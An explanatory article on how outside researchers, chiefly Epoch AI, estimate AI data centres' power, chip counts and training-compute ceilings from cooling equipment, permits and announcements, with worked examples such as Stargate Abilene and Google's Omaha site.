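# Estimating from a data centre's power whether it could train a frontier AI model

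## What is being estimated, and why start from electricity?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. The electricity needed by the largest could power a city the size of San Diego, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Owners seldom publish what computers their sites contain, so outside researchers estimate it. They work out how much power a site can give its computers, infer how many chips that power could run, and add up the chips' computing speed. Multiplying that speed by time gives a ceiling on the computation a developer could use there to train one model. Some laws set thresholds for training computation. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold applies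 to the computation actually used to train a model, whereas a site's estimated capacity is only the most that could be used there.

### A rate and a total

Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the model does better on a very large set of examples. Every adjustment takes additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total FLOP used to train one model is its training compute, the usual measure of how much work went into it. A machine's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The two abbreviations are easy to confuse, but FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed.

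Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares a tablet's computing speed with the computation needed to train a frontier model. The AI circuitry in a 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion operations a second, or 3.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the tablet's rate, that would take 1.3 × 10^13 seconds, or roughly 400,000 years, though in practice the tablet would lack the memory to begin. A data centre's FLOP/s is also a rate, and any rate reaches any total eventually, so comparing it with 10^25 FLOP requires stating how long the machines run.

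### Chips, and the power around them

A chip here is a processor built for the multiplications that AI models need, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A cluster is a large collection of these chips on one campus. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which defines a cluster for Epoch's older dataset, says that only some clusters have the fast network links that make them AI supercomputers.

A chip's speed depends on precision, which is how many bits it uses for each number. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. As far as outsiders know, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity, so analysts halve the figures to about 989 and 1,979 trillion. Chips don't sustain even these peak rates during training, because they spend some of the time waiting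 for data and for other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes to useful training work.

Sites hold different chips, so the catalogues convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A site's H100e count is its peak rate of operations divided by that of one H100 at a stated precision, normally 8 bits for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

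A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is the maker's rated power for one chip under sustained load, up to 700 watts for an H100. A site needs much more power than its chips' combined TDP. Each chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and network links, and the servers need switches between them. IT power is the power available to all of this equipment. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, which also covers cooling, conversion losses and lighting. For data centres built around Nvidia's GB200 servers, Epoch AI estimates that the servers need 1.53 times their chips' TDP, all IT equipment needs 1.14 times the servers' power, and the facility needs 1.4 times the IT power. Each watt of chip TDP therefore requires about 2.44 watts of facility power.

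The last of those factors is a variant of power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy a facility uses over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Google reports a PUE of 1.09, meaning 0.09 watts of overhead for every watt of computing, and cites a survey in which the average for 2025 was 1.54. Capacity estimates use peak PUE, which is the same ratio at the site's maximum power draw. It tends to be slightly higher than the ratio for a typical year because cooling demand is highest on hot days.

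So a bare figure in megawatts is ambiguous. Some operators quote IT capacity and others total facility power, according to Cleanview, a company that sells a data-centre tracker. Two buildings were running in March 2026 at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI recorded 206 MW of IT power for them and 288 MW of facility power, about 40% more.

A site with more power can also have less computing speed. In Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known AI data centre, at 1,037 MW, and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle, while Colossus 2 runs mainly on Nvidia's.

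### Why outsiders start from power

Few AI developers disclose how much compute they use to train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 14 AI companies on what they disclose, found that only IBM and Writer give the compute of their final training runs. Disclosure is poorest for the models that took the most compute. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the length of training are no longer public for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With those quantities, one could calculate training compute directly.

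Counting chips is hardly easier. Developers rarely say which chips they have, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, so even a complete list of purchases would not show who uses them. The sales figures in Epoch AI's chip-sales data are also estimates, which its *Methodology* derives from Nvidia's revenue and from reported or estimated prices. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information on the training hardware for at least 40 per cent of top models.

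Electricity meter readings would help, but operators guard those too. Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* reports that no US federal body tracks how much electricity data centres use, since surveys of utilities sort customers into broad classes such as commercial and industrial. Starting from electricity therefore means using a site's equipment to infer its capacity, the most power it is equipped to draw.

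That equipment is hard to conceal. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and an AI data centre packs its chips so densely that the machinery that expels the heat has to stand outdoors, on the roof or along the walls. Satellites can photograph this machinery, the substation that connects the site to the grid, and the rows of backup generators. The generators usually burn diesel, so the operator normally needs an air-quality permit, and local governments often publish the permit documents online.

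Researchers have also used other outward signs. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates missing power capacities with a machine-learning model whose inputs include a building's floor area and the local climate. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) uses a NASA satellite to track rising nitrogen oxide emissions from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. The plant is about 1.5 kilometres from the data centre, across the state line in Mississippi.

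Another advantage of power over floor area or money spent is that it limits how many chips can run at a site at once, however many the owner has bought. The method is therefore useful for estimating the most computing a site could do, but much less useful for working out what its chips are doing.

### Who keeps the catalogues

Epoch AI opened its Frontier Data Centers Hub on 4 November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The hub has since grown to 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the hub puts its coverage at 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30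 to 79 per cent.

Anyone can read the hub, which is intended for researchers, policymakers, investors and the public. Each entry gives a site's power, H100e, estimated cost and construction history, with the main sources and a spreadsheet of the calculations. Where Epoch AI has a view, the entry also names the owner of the chips and the AI developers that use them, and tags each name as confident, likely or speculative. Jean-Stanislas Denain, an Epoch AI researcher quoted by Jacobs in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, says the hub exists because insiders have plenty of proprietary data and most other people have none. The hub treats buildings within about 10 kilometres of one another as a single site if they share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network joins them.

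For an older dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues worked in the other direction, from chip counts to power. They gathered 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, largely from company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and records of notable AI models. Where an owner had stated the number of chips, they estimated power by multiplying that number by TDP, an allowance for the rest of the server, and PUE. This method works only as long as owners announce their chip counts. They estimated that the dataset captured 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, later renamed it GPU Clusters and now directs readers to the data-centre hub instead.

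The private catalogues are larger. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 facilities in its *Datacenter Industry Model*, using property records, permits, power data, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, and forecasts their IT power to 2032. It sells the model to cloud companies, chip and equipment makers, and investors as a workbook updated quarterly. It also advertises a building-by-building split of OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts between training and inference (running finished models for users), which the public catalogues lack. If those figures are good, they would settle much of what follows, but outsiders can hardly check them. Pilz and colleagues observe that commercial databases usually don't disclose their methods and sources or open their data to public analysis.

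### From a chiller to a legal line

The calculation has five steps. The table shows them for Stargate Abilene as of late 2026, except that the chip record in the second row dates from May and covers only part of the site.

| Link | Stargate Abilene | What the estimator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible equipment → power | Rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each; 824 MW of IT power | The owner sized the cooling to the computers inside |
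| Power → chips | One record: 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips | The chip type is right, and the chips fill the available power |
| Chips → peak rate | 1,018,696 H100e, or about 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits | The data sheet's rate applies at the precision used in training |
| Peak rate → total over a period | At most 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP a day | One training run has every chip, for a known time and at a known utilisation (here 100 per cent) |
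| Total → legal line | 10^25 FLOP after about 83 minutes | The law counts the same operations, for a model that someone trained |

The capacity figures in the first three rows come from Epoch AI's catalogue, which reports only how fast a site could compute. Calculating the last two rows requires choosing a period and a utilisation, then multiplying. The 83-minute figure is based on the most generous assumption possible, that every chip runs at its peak from the first second.

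### "Could", "did" and "is covered"

Three claims need different evidence: that a site like Abilene could train a model above the line, that it has done so, and that the law applies to it. The eighty-three-minute figure supports only the first.

Whether a site could train such a model depends on its hardware and the time available, which the chain above addresses. The largest sites exceed the requirement by so much that even a large error in the power estimate would not change the answer.

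A site's capacity is poor evidence that someone actually trained such a model there. Companies use these buildings to experiment, to train and to serve customers, and one site may do all three. The hub names users for 71 of its 96 sites, some only tentatively, and knowing who uses a site does not establish what they run there. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. This estimate covers one company in one year, and companies rarely publish the split, but it is reason enough not to infer a model's size from a site's capacity.

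Whether a law applies depends on the particular model and the company responsible for it. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the total compute used to train a model, whereas a building has only a rate of computation. Even if a developer confirmed that it had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train one model at Abilene, a lawyer would still have to ask whether the model is general-purpose and whether its provider offers it in the EU, neither of which can be determined from satellite images.

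## How does a catalogue work out how much power a site has?

Researchers estimate a site's power capacity from the equipment outside its buildings, permit files, and announcements by companies and grid operators. These sources all give figures in megawatts, but often not for the IT power that Epoch AI wants for its catalogue. Backup generators indicate how much load the owner means to keep running in a blackout, and a grid operator's forecast may include buildings where construction hasn't started.

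### Cooling units, generators and substations

Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to count in satellite images, because it has to remove about as much heat as the computers give off. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some of its water into a stream of air, and its fan looks like a round opening several metres across from above. An air-cooled chiller is a box topped with a grid of smaller fans, which blow outside air over a coil of refrigerant. These smaller fans are generally distinct only in images finer than 30 centimetres per pixel, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, where satellites can't image them.

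Backup generators are thin rectangles in regular rows beside the main buildings and, unlike chillers, have no fans on top. Multiplying their number by their rating gives the load they could carry. Owners often size them for the site's peak demand, so this figure can be a good check on facility power. But backup capacity is sometimes far below the peak, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an extreme case. The company considers the grid at its Fairwater site near Atlanta reliable enough to do without on-site generation for the GPUs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the site at 636 MW of IT power, most of which a count of generators would miss.

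Substations, which step the grid's high voltage down for the site, limit how much grid power can come in. They usually look like a grey slab covered with metal frames and transformers, though in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates they may be indoors, and in China a plain rectangular building often covers them. Owners build substations for the finished campus, so their capacity can be much higher than the site's current working capacity. Stargate Abilene has a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW one, which together roughly match the 1.15 GW of facility power that the catalogue's figures imply for all eight buildings. In January 2026, however, the larger substation was nearly finished while only two buildings were running, with 288 MW between them. An estimate of the site's working capacity based on the substations would have been about four times too high that month.

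In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites can't see indoor hardware, but argues that images can still support broad estimates of capacity and independent checks on construction. These positions are fairly close, since cooling equipment limits how much power a site could use, but Heim and Pilz are right that a photograph of it doesn't show how much the site is using.

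### Permits and announcements

A permit can give the exact number and rating of machines that appear only as grey rectangles in an image. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025), for example, allows Amazon to install 234 main emergency generators at New Carlisle, each with a capacity of 2,750 kW, which together could supply 644 MW. The permit may not cover the whole campus, since companies may apply for permits piece by piece. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* cites one air permit application for the northern portion of the site and another permit for Buildings 19 to 32, which don't exist yet.

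The kind of permit also matters, because two correct permits for the same site can differ by more than a factor of two. The permits for Google's site in north-west Omaha, Nebraska, are in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC, a company that represents Google, as Gonzalez reported in *Google Seeks To Stretch Farther In Northwest Omaha* (2023). The construction permit of March 2023 allowed 176 main emergency generators. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), which accompanies a draft operating permit from the state's environment agency, lists only 81, because an operating permit leaves out equipment that the owner has not yet installed. A notice from July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*, proposes to allow another 76 main generators and 24 more cooling towers. For sites elsewhere, permits may not be public, since local governments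 differ in what they publish.

Companies sometimes announce a site's power in impact reports, on earnings calls or, in Elon Musk's case, on X. These figures come from people who know how much power the site has, but they are often for a future stage of the project. For example, Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that Amazon gave New Carlisle's capacity as 2,250 MW in filings with Indiana's utility regulator, which is roughly what the campus would need once every planned building is up.

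Grid operators' figures have the same weakness. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists 369 MW of IT power running there, rising to 737 MW when a second building opens in early 2027. It notes that MISO's figure doesn't fully match its own. Cooling and other overheads would account for only a small part of the difference.

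### From fans to megawatts

Where the cooling units are visible, Epoch AI estimates the heat that each one can remove and then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The capacity per unit comes from a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its inputs are the type of unit and the measures of size visible in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Because of this extra heat, the cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power.

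Peak PUE is usually an assumption. The default is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value. The higher default is close to the average PUE of 1.44 that an industry survey found for data centres of at least 30 MW. Hyperscalers tend to have a lower PUE, while sites that cool with air alone have a higher PUE than sites that evaporate water. A site with 100 MW of IT power would have a facility power of 120 MW with the lower default and 140 MW with the higher one.

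Epoch AI's worked example is a building at the Omaha site. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres in diameter, and the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. To check this, Epoch AI used the flow of cooling water in a state permit, 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

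144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but they cover different equipment. NDEE lists 14 cooling towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons a minute. The total of 144,480 gallons a minute includes all 28 cells, so a single building with seven towers has only about 106 MW of cooling.

The error seems to be in the example's caption, not the catalogue. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each of the first two buildings 79 MW of IT power, or 158 MW for the pair. If the 210.5 MW covers both buildings, the cooling overhead is 210.5 ÷ 158, or 1.33. That is a little high for a site with a default peak PUE of 1.2, perhaps because Google has spare cooling or Epoch AI assumed a higher ratio here. If the 210.5 MW covered only one building, the overhead would be 2.7, which makes no sense. Cleanview lists the first building at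 87 MW, which also suggests that the 210.5 MW covers both.

The generators at Omaha offer another check. The permit lists their fuel consumption but not their electrical output. If they are as efficient as Amazon's in Indiana, the 81 generators could supply about 210 MW, which matches the cooling figure only by coincidence. With the default peak PUE, the two buildings need 158 × 1.2, or 190 MW, so the generators could power both with a modest margin. They could not power two buildings that each needed 210 MW of cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a third building opened around the end of June 2026, bringing the site to 237 MW of IT power. At the same PUE, that is about 284 MW of facility power.

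### How accurate the estimates are

The same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on the conditions its owner runs it under, so based on product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity and found its estimates nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

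The 77% to 118% range probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so estimates for new sites may well be less accurate. Some of the reference values are also estimates. After further analysis, Epoch AI more cautiously says that an IT power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a true value between 71 and 140 MW, and about one estimate in five will be off by more than that.

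The best protection against a bad estimate is a second source that doesn't depend on the first. Stargate Abilene is unusually well documented, and Epoch AI has six sources on its power. Some are direct reports, and others are calculations from the cooling equipment or the chips. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI didn't average them but judged 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, to be the most trustworthy and consistent figure. The catalogue lists a slightly lower figure of 144 MW per building, which is 103 MW of IT power multiplied by 1.4.

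A seventh source appeared in September 2026, when Oracle, which owns the chips, announced on an earnings call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* points out that this is exactly six times 103 MW. The match is good evidence that 103 MW is right, but it doesn't test the cooling model, because it compares Oracle's figure with the 103 MW per building that Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported.

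### Fairwater and the AWS buildings

The cooling model's worst known error occurred when Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and mistook fans for cooling towers. The model's estimate was 1.5 GW, which Epoch AI considered unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled.

The mistake is easy to understand, because from above the building's fans look like those of cooling towers. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 of them along the exterior, each twenty feet (6.1 metres) across, which cool a sealed loop of liquid through metal fins. Nothing evaporates, so each fan removes far less heat than a cooling tower's fan would. At Omaha, where water does evaporate, each 5.5-metre fan accounts for about 7.5 MW. At that rate, adjusted for fan size, the 172 larger fans would account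 for about 1.6 GW, close to the mistaken figure. Epoch AI now puts the building at 369 MW of IT power, or roughly 2 MW per fan, and no longer lists the cooling model among its sources for the site.

The public estimate took longer to come down. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected 3.3 GW for four buildings by late 2027, at around a gigawatt each, and described these numbers as more speculative than its others. The current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power from eleven buildings in 2028. Part of the change is due to Microsoft redesigning most of the campus. But the first building already looked complete from above when the projection came out, so the drop in its estimate from about a gigawatt to well under half of that is a correction.

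SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring, gives a still lower figure. It flew a thermal camera over the site in August 2026, and its *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) lists the first facility as two halls of 72 MW and 42 MW. That is 114 MW in total, less than a third of Epoch AI's 369 MW. Microsoft's description of the Fairwater design fits the higher estimate better. Microsoft describes each Fairwater data centre as a single cluster and puts the scale of its network at hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Fairwater racks draw about 140 kW and hold up to 72 GPUs each, so 114 MW would run some 59,000 GPUs, while 369 MW would run about 190,000.

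An error of a factor of four is easy to notice because the power estimate is absurd for a building of that size, but a misidentification that changed the estimate by a third would probably go unnoticed.

Amazon's standard data centre takes in outdoor air directly and has no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI treats it as beyond the scope of the cooling model. New Carlisle, which has the most IT power of any site in the catalogue, uses this kind of building, and an analyst who looked only for cooling equipment would miss it. Epoch AI instead based its figure of 1,037 MW for the site on permits, generators, satellite images and press reports. In October 2025, the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there. Epoch AI considers this consistent with the 398 MW it had assigned to the seven buildings then open. It expects Amazon's design to become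 less workable as companies pack chips more densely.

### Planned, permitted, installed, operating

Even a perfect estimate of a building's power doesn't establish whether the building is running. For New Carlisle, the possible answers to that question differ widely.

| Kind of figure | New Carlisle |
|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 2,250 MW, from Amazon's filings with the utility regulator |
| Permitted capacity | About 2,300 MW of facility power, including Buildings 19 to 32 |
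| Installed, not yet operating | Buildings 17 and 18 in June 2026, with roofs on and generators and cooling still going in |
| Operating capacity | 1,037 MW of IT power in October 2026, or about 1,240 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 |
| Average draw | Perhaps 750 to 1,000 MW, if the site uses 60% to 80% of its operating capacity |

Plans are the least reliable of these. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* cites OpenAI's decision to drop an expansion of the Abilene site as evidence that plans can change even after construction has begun. Schedules also slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, but at the end of that July its records showed four buildings running, with 412 MW of IT power, or about 580 MW of facility power.

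Operating dates are mostly careful guesswork. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI used a rule of thumb that a building starts up about five months after its roof is complete, and added time when the generators looked unfinished. At Abilene in March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but had fewer cars parked beside them than the two working buildings, which Epoch AI took as a sign that they were still ramping up. It estimated that they were operational by 23 May 2026. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reported that in June they still weren't online, citing a press release from Crusoe. If Cleanview is right, the catalogue gave the site twice its working capacity for some weeks, a bigger error than the cooling model usually makes. The present figure of 824 MW also depends on guessed dates, because a quarter of it comes from Buildings 7 and 8,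 for which Oracle gave none. Epoch AI put their opening at 1 November by assuming that they would take as long as Building 3 had.

Thermal images can help, because working equipment is warm. On its flight over Fairwater, SynMax found some banks of the cooling array distinctly warmer than others, which it read as partial or rising load. The other hall gave no strong signal, but its cooling units are on the sides of the building, where a camera overhead can't see them, so this was not evidence that the hall was off.

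### Capacity, draw and mislabelled megawatts

Even a fully open site doesn't use its whole capacity all the time. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Some sites may exceed that range. Amazon told Indiana's regulator that New Carlisle could run at 90%, according to Government Technology. Someone who enters a metered average as capacity will usually underestimate capacity by 20% to 40%. Treating capacity as average consumption overstates a site's electricity use by between a quarter and two-thirds. The wording of sources encourages both mistakes. For example, Epoch AI's overview page describes New Carlisle as "drawing 1,037 MW", which is the site's capacity.

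Because owners may quote either IT or facility power, an analyst can also convert a figure that needs no conversion. Oracle's 618 megawatts (MW) was evidently IT power. An analyst who took it for facility power and divided by 1.4 would have put the six buildings at 441 MW. That error is as large as the factor within which Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to fall, and an analyst could make it without misreading any image. An analyst comparing old and new versions of a catalogue could also confuse the two kinds of power. The Epoch AI hub's headline figure was facility power when the hub opened in 2025 and is now IT power.

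One remedy is to record which kind of power figure each source gives. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which estimates the annual electricity use of AI data centres, ranks nine ways of finding a site's power and uses the highest-ranked one available, even if another gives a larger figure. Reported IT power and validated site power rank first, and a direct power figure of uncertain meaning ranks last. The calculation then multiplies by PUE only if the figure was for IT power, and applies separate factors for how much of the site is complete and how heavily it is used over the year.

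Without that bookkeeping, an unlabelled figure can mean very different things. Suppose a press release lists a site at "100 MW". If that is IT capacity, no conversion is needed. If it is facility capacity, the IT capacity is between 71 and 83 MW, depending on which default peak PUE applies. If it is the whole facility's average draw, the IT capacity is between 89 and 139 MW. If it is the IT equipment's average draw, the IT capacity is between 125 and 167 MW.

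## How are megawatts turned into chips and computing speed?

To get from IT power to a number of chips, an analyst divides by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it. Epoch AI uses this formula:

chips = IT power ÷ (TDP × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads are the ratios of server power to chip TDP and of IT power to server power. Two more steps give the computing speed:

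peak rate = chips × FLOP/s per chip

H100e = peak rate ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s)

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and runs H100s. Nvidia's standard server for them holds eight chips and is rated at 10.2 kW. The chips' TDP totals 8 × 700 W = 5.6 kW, so the server overhead is 10.2 ÷ 5.6 = 1.82. Epoch AI's figure for IT overhead is 1.14. Each H100 therefore needs 700 W × 1.82 × 1.14, or about 1,450 W, and 100 MW can run about 69,000 of them. Their combined peak rate is 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers.

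### What the overheads do to one site

Epoch AI uses the same IT overhead for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 chips. It calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' chips, including Google's and Huawei's, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, also taken from the GB200 NVL72. Google's and Huawei's servers need not have the same ratio as Nvidia's, so this assumption weakens estimates for their sites.

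Pilz and colleagues, who worked from chip counts to power, used a slightly different formula:

facility power = TDP × chips × 2.03 × PUE

Their factor of 2.03 covers ordinary processors, network switches and storage, so it replaces both of Epoch AI's overheads. They took it from the specifications of Nvidia's H100 server and applied it to every chip, which they list as a limitation. For 2025 they assumed a PUE of 1.10, much lower than Epoch AI's defaults for peak PUE.

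The table applies both sets of factors to Colossus, xAI's predecessor to Colossus 2, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. Both chips are rated at 700 W, so their combined TDP is 140 MW. The last column shows how many chips an analyst would infer from 300 MW of facility power.

| Factors | IT power of Colossus | Facility power of Colossus | Chips inferred from 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
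| Pilz and colleagues: 2.03, PUE 1.10 | 284 MW | 313 MW | 192,000 |
| Epoch AI, H100 servers: 2.08, peak PUE 1.4 | 291 MW | 407 MW | 147,000 |
| Epoch AI, GB200 servers: 1.74, peak PUE 1.4 | 244 MW | 341 MW | 176,000 |

The two methods agree to within about 2% on the IT power of an H100 site. Most of the gap in the last column comes from PUE, so it disappears if the analyst has a good figure for IT power. Using the GB200 factor for H100s is a separate mistake that makes the chip count 19% too high.

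Estimates can also easily count the network's power twice or leave it out. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* points out that the 10.2 kW rating of Nvidia's H200 server excludes the external network, whereas the GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's equivalent are complete racks.

### Rated power and measured power

These factors are all based on rated power, which servers seldom reach. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured how much power servers with eight H100s draw during training. It combined five-minute readings from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with two-second readings that the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud had published for up to 64 servers training together. The nine workloads included image classifiers and language models with up to 175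 billion parameters.

| Condition | Power per server | Share of the 10.2 kW rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.8 kW | 18% |
| Image classifier with small batches, average | 4.6 kW | 45% |
| 175-billion-parameter language model on 64 servers, average | 7.67 kW | 75% |
| 13-billion-parameter language model on one server, average | 7.79 kW | 76% |
| Stress test of every processor | 8.4 kW | 82% |
| Highest reading in any training run | 8.76 kW | 86% |

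No workload averaged more than 76% of the rating. The image classifier's figure was unusually low because its chips spent much of their time waiting for memory. In the language-model runs, power also dipped whenever the chips waited for one another's results.

Using rated power tends to make the chip count too low, by an amount that depends on how the owner planned the site. An owner who reserved 10.2 kW for every server would have the 69,000 H100s that the formula gives for 100 MW. An owner who planned for the highest measured power draw could fit about 80,000 into the same IT power. If the 100 MW was a metered average during training, the site would have about 90,000, and the formula's answer would be 24% too low. The result is therefore not an upper bound, because the site could have more computing speed than the formula gives.

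Some of this bias may cancel out in Epoch AI's catalogue. Some reference values for its cooling model came from chip counts and rated power, so the model may overestimate the power such sites draw. But dividing that estimate by rated power again would bring the chip count back to about the right number.

The biggest measured run used 512 chips, while commercial developers train on tens of thousands. All of the chips were H100s, and the gap between rated and measured power may be different for the GB200 or Google's TPUs.

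### Guessing which chips a site has

The formula needs a TDP and a peak rate, so the analyst has to know the type of chip. Epoch AI usually doesn't know it, so it assumes the building contains the chips that the site's owner was acquiring about a quarter before the building opened. This gives a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips for a Google building that opened in the first quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft building open by the second quarter of 2025.

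The ownership data are estimates too. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts with its sales estimates, which it divides among chip models using remarks on earnings calls. It then assigns the chips to owners using Nvidia's disclosure that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from a few large cloud companies, along with analysts' estimates of each company's share. For 2025, Epoch AI settled on 21% for Microsoft, about 13% for Meta and about 9% each for Amazon and Google, after checking some of the shares against the companies' capital spending. It assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them.

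This is a reasonable way to estimate what a company owns, but only a rough guide to what is in a particular building. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales in proportion to these shares, so it gives all the cloud companies much the same mix of Nvidia chips in a given quarter, whatever they ordered. Google and Amazon also use chips of their own. The research firm Omdia estimated that Google bought 169,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, and an image of a Google building would not show whether it held those or TPUs. If a company takes longer than the assumed one quarter to install its chips, the building will have an older generation, and less computing speed, than Epoch AI estimates.

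Using the ownership data risks circular reasoning, because some of the data come from the data-centre catalogue. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chip holdings from the capacity of xAI's sites, and its figures for Amazon draw partly on its analysis of Amazon's sites. If it overestimated the number of chips at Colossus 2, its estimate of xAI's holdings would rise by the same amount, and checking one against the other wouldn't reveal the error. To avoid this, Epoch AI uses only the parts of the ownership data that don't depend on the catalogue. For xAI's sites, it therefore has to get the chip type from other evidence, such as Elon Musk's posts.

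### Omaha: the same power, ten times the computing speed

Google's site in Omaha shows how strongly computing speed per megawatt depends on the chip type. Epoch AI estimates that the site's 237 MW of IT power supports 199,000 H100e, and projects that 395 MW will support 904,000 in the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow by a factor of 1.7, while computing speed per megawatt would grow by a factor of 2.7, from 840 to 2,290 H100e. Newer chips would therefore account for more of the growth than the added power would.

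Epoch AI assigns each of the five buildings the same 79 MW of IT power, so differences between them come entirely from the chips it assumes each one uses.

| Building | Opening date | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
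| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

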